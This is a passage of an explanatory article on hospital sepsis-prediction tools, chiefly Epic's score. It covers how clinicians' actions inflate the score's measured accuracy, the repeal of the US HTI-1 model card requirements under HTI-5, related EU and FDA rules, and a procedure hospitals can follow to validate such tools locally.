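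When Dutta and colleagues also excluded scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. But they had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to the first culture or antibiotic, so this exclusion could hardly have changed the result. Excluding scores after the first order for lactate, which was not part of that definition, lowered the AUC to 0.75. The new version may therefore still benefit from doctors' suspicions, although having less information could again explain part of the drop.

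Many hospitals had not switched. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 the original.

### The American rule and its repeal

A hospital that receives a risk-scoring tool would want to know where its developer trained it, what it predicts and which inputs it uses. For a short time, US rules required many developers to provide this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for record software. More than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review, so the programme's conditions affect almost the whole hospital market.

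A rule known as HTI-1 added conditions for predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that it covered software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify or recommend. Developers did not have to offer such tools, but from January 2025 those who did had to give users 31 pieces of information, called *source attributes*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

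- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers had to name uses outside the tool's scope, describe training and test data, and write in plain language. Such documents are often called *model cards*. The rule also required developers to manage their tools' risks.

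In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, which would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, in the words of ONC's summary of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency's reasons are a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the government's policy of deregulating AI.

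ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it is narrower than the proposal and removes only 14 criteria, but it still eliminates the model cards. The final text of HTI-5 (2026) was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January. In early December the old requirements are still formally in force. Once they end, hospitals can still ask for the information in the model cards when they negotiate a contract.

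### Europe and the FDA

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than HTI-1 for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. Their instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the accuracy measured in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the training and test data. A separate article requires developers to take account of the geographical and practical setting in which people will use the system, which is close to requiring them to check whether the training context matches the place of use.

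The Act as adopted applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year. Either way, a hospital buying such a device in late 2026 can't yet rely on these duties.

In 2021 the FDA, which reviews medical devices in the US, and the Canadian and British regulators published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in devices. Under one of them, developers should keep test data independent of training data, and consider patients, data collection and sites as possible links between the two. A random split of one hospital's records would not meet that standard. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that a sepsis tool from the company Bayesian Health has received FDA clearance.

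### What disclosure can and cannot reveal

Supporters of model cards argue that a hospital can use them to compare its own patients and routines with the training context. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter to ONC about the proposal, compared the cards to nutrition labels. For example, with a card listing antibiotics as an input to the sepsis score and defining onset as the moment a clinician intervened, a careful reader would have seen that the score might follow doctors' decisions.

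Critics object to the cost and doubt that the cards help patients. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports projected savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it is a poor guide to the cost of model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the cards in its first statement. The doubt about benefit is harder to dismiss. Epic says its customers already had access to the formula and inputs, yet hundreds of hospitals adopted the score before it was independently tested.

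A card's usefulness also depends on what developers write in it. In 2024, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 voluntary model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations and evaluation much less often. Most of these models were not medical tools, and a legal requirement might produce fuller answers. No comparable count seems to exist for the HTI-1 cards, and the requirement will have lasted only about two years.

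Even in a complete and honest card, developers can disclose only the dependences they know about. A card for the 1990s pneumonia networks could have accurately listed asthma among the inputs, named the hospitals and reported the AUC of 0.86 without revealing that the networks probably treated asthma as protective. The developers would not have known to include this in the section on known risks if another program had not happened to produce a readable rule.

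Cards could still include better questions, such as which inputs record a decision by staff, who decides when the outcome has occurred, and how patients were treated beforehand. Developers usually know the answers or can find them out, even if nobody has found a shortcut, and readers can use the answers to decide where to look for one.

### Testing locally before use

The differences between hospitals are the best argument for local tests. In the four-site study, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. A nine-hospital study found that the first version performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends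 on hospital factors*. Yet hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues.

The studies of Epic's score suggest a practical procedure:

1. Run the model silently, so that its alerts do not change what doctors do.
2. Decide what counts as a case and when it begins, preferably under more than one definition.
3. Measure the AUC, the missed cases and the number of false alarms at several thresholds.
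4. Repeat the analysis with only the scores that came before doctors acted.
5. Report admitted patients separately from those who went straight home.

This takes staff and enough patients. A hospital with 5,000 visits and a sepsis rate of 2% would have 100 cases. If the model caught 60 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Small hospitals may need to pool their results with those of similar hospitals or rely on the developer's results.

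If the developer has tuned a model on a hospital's own records, a test on later records from that hospital is close to an internal test. It can show that the model works there now, but the hospital would need to repeat it after a change of routine, such as a new policy on ordering blood tests.

A silent test would not have exposed the asthma rule, because while the score stayed hidden, patients with asthma would have continued to go to intensive care and survive, as the model predicted. To find the problem before it harmed anyone, the hospital would have needed to read the model's terms or check what treatment patients had received in each group with a surprisingly low score.
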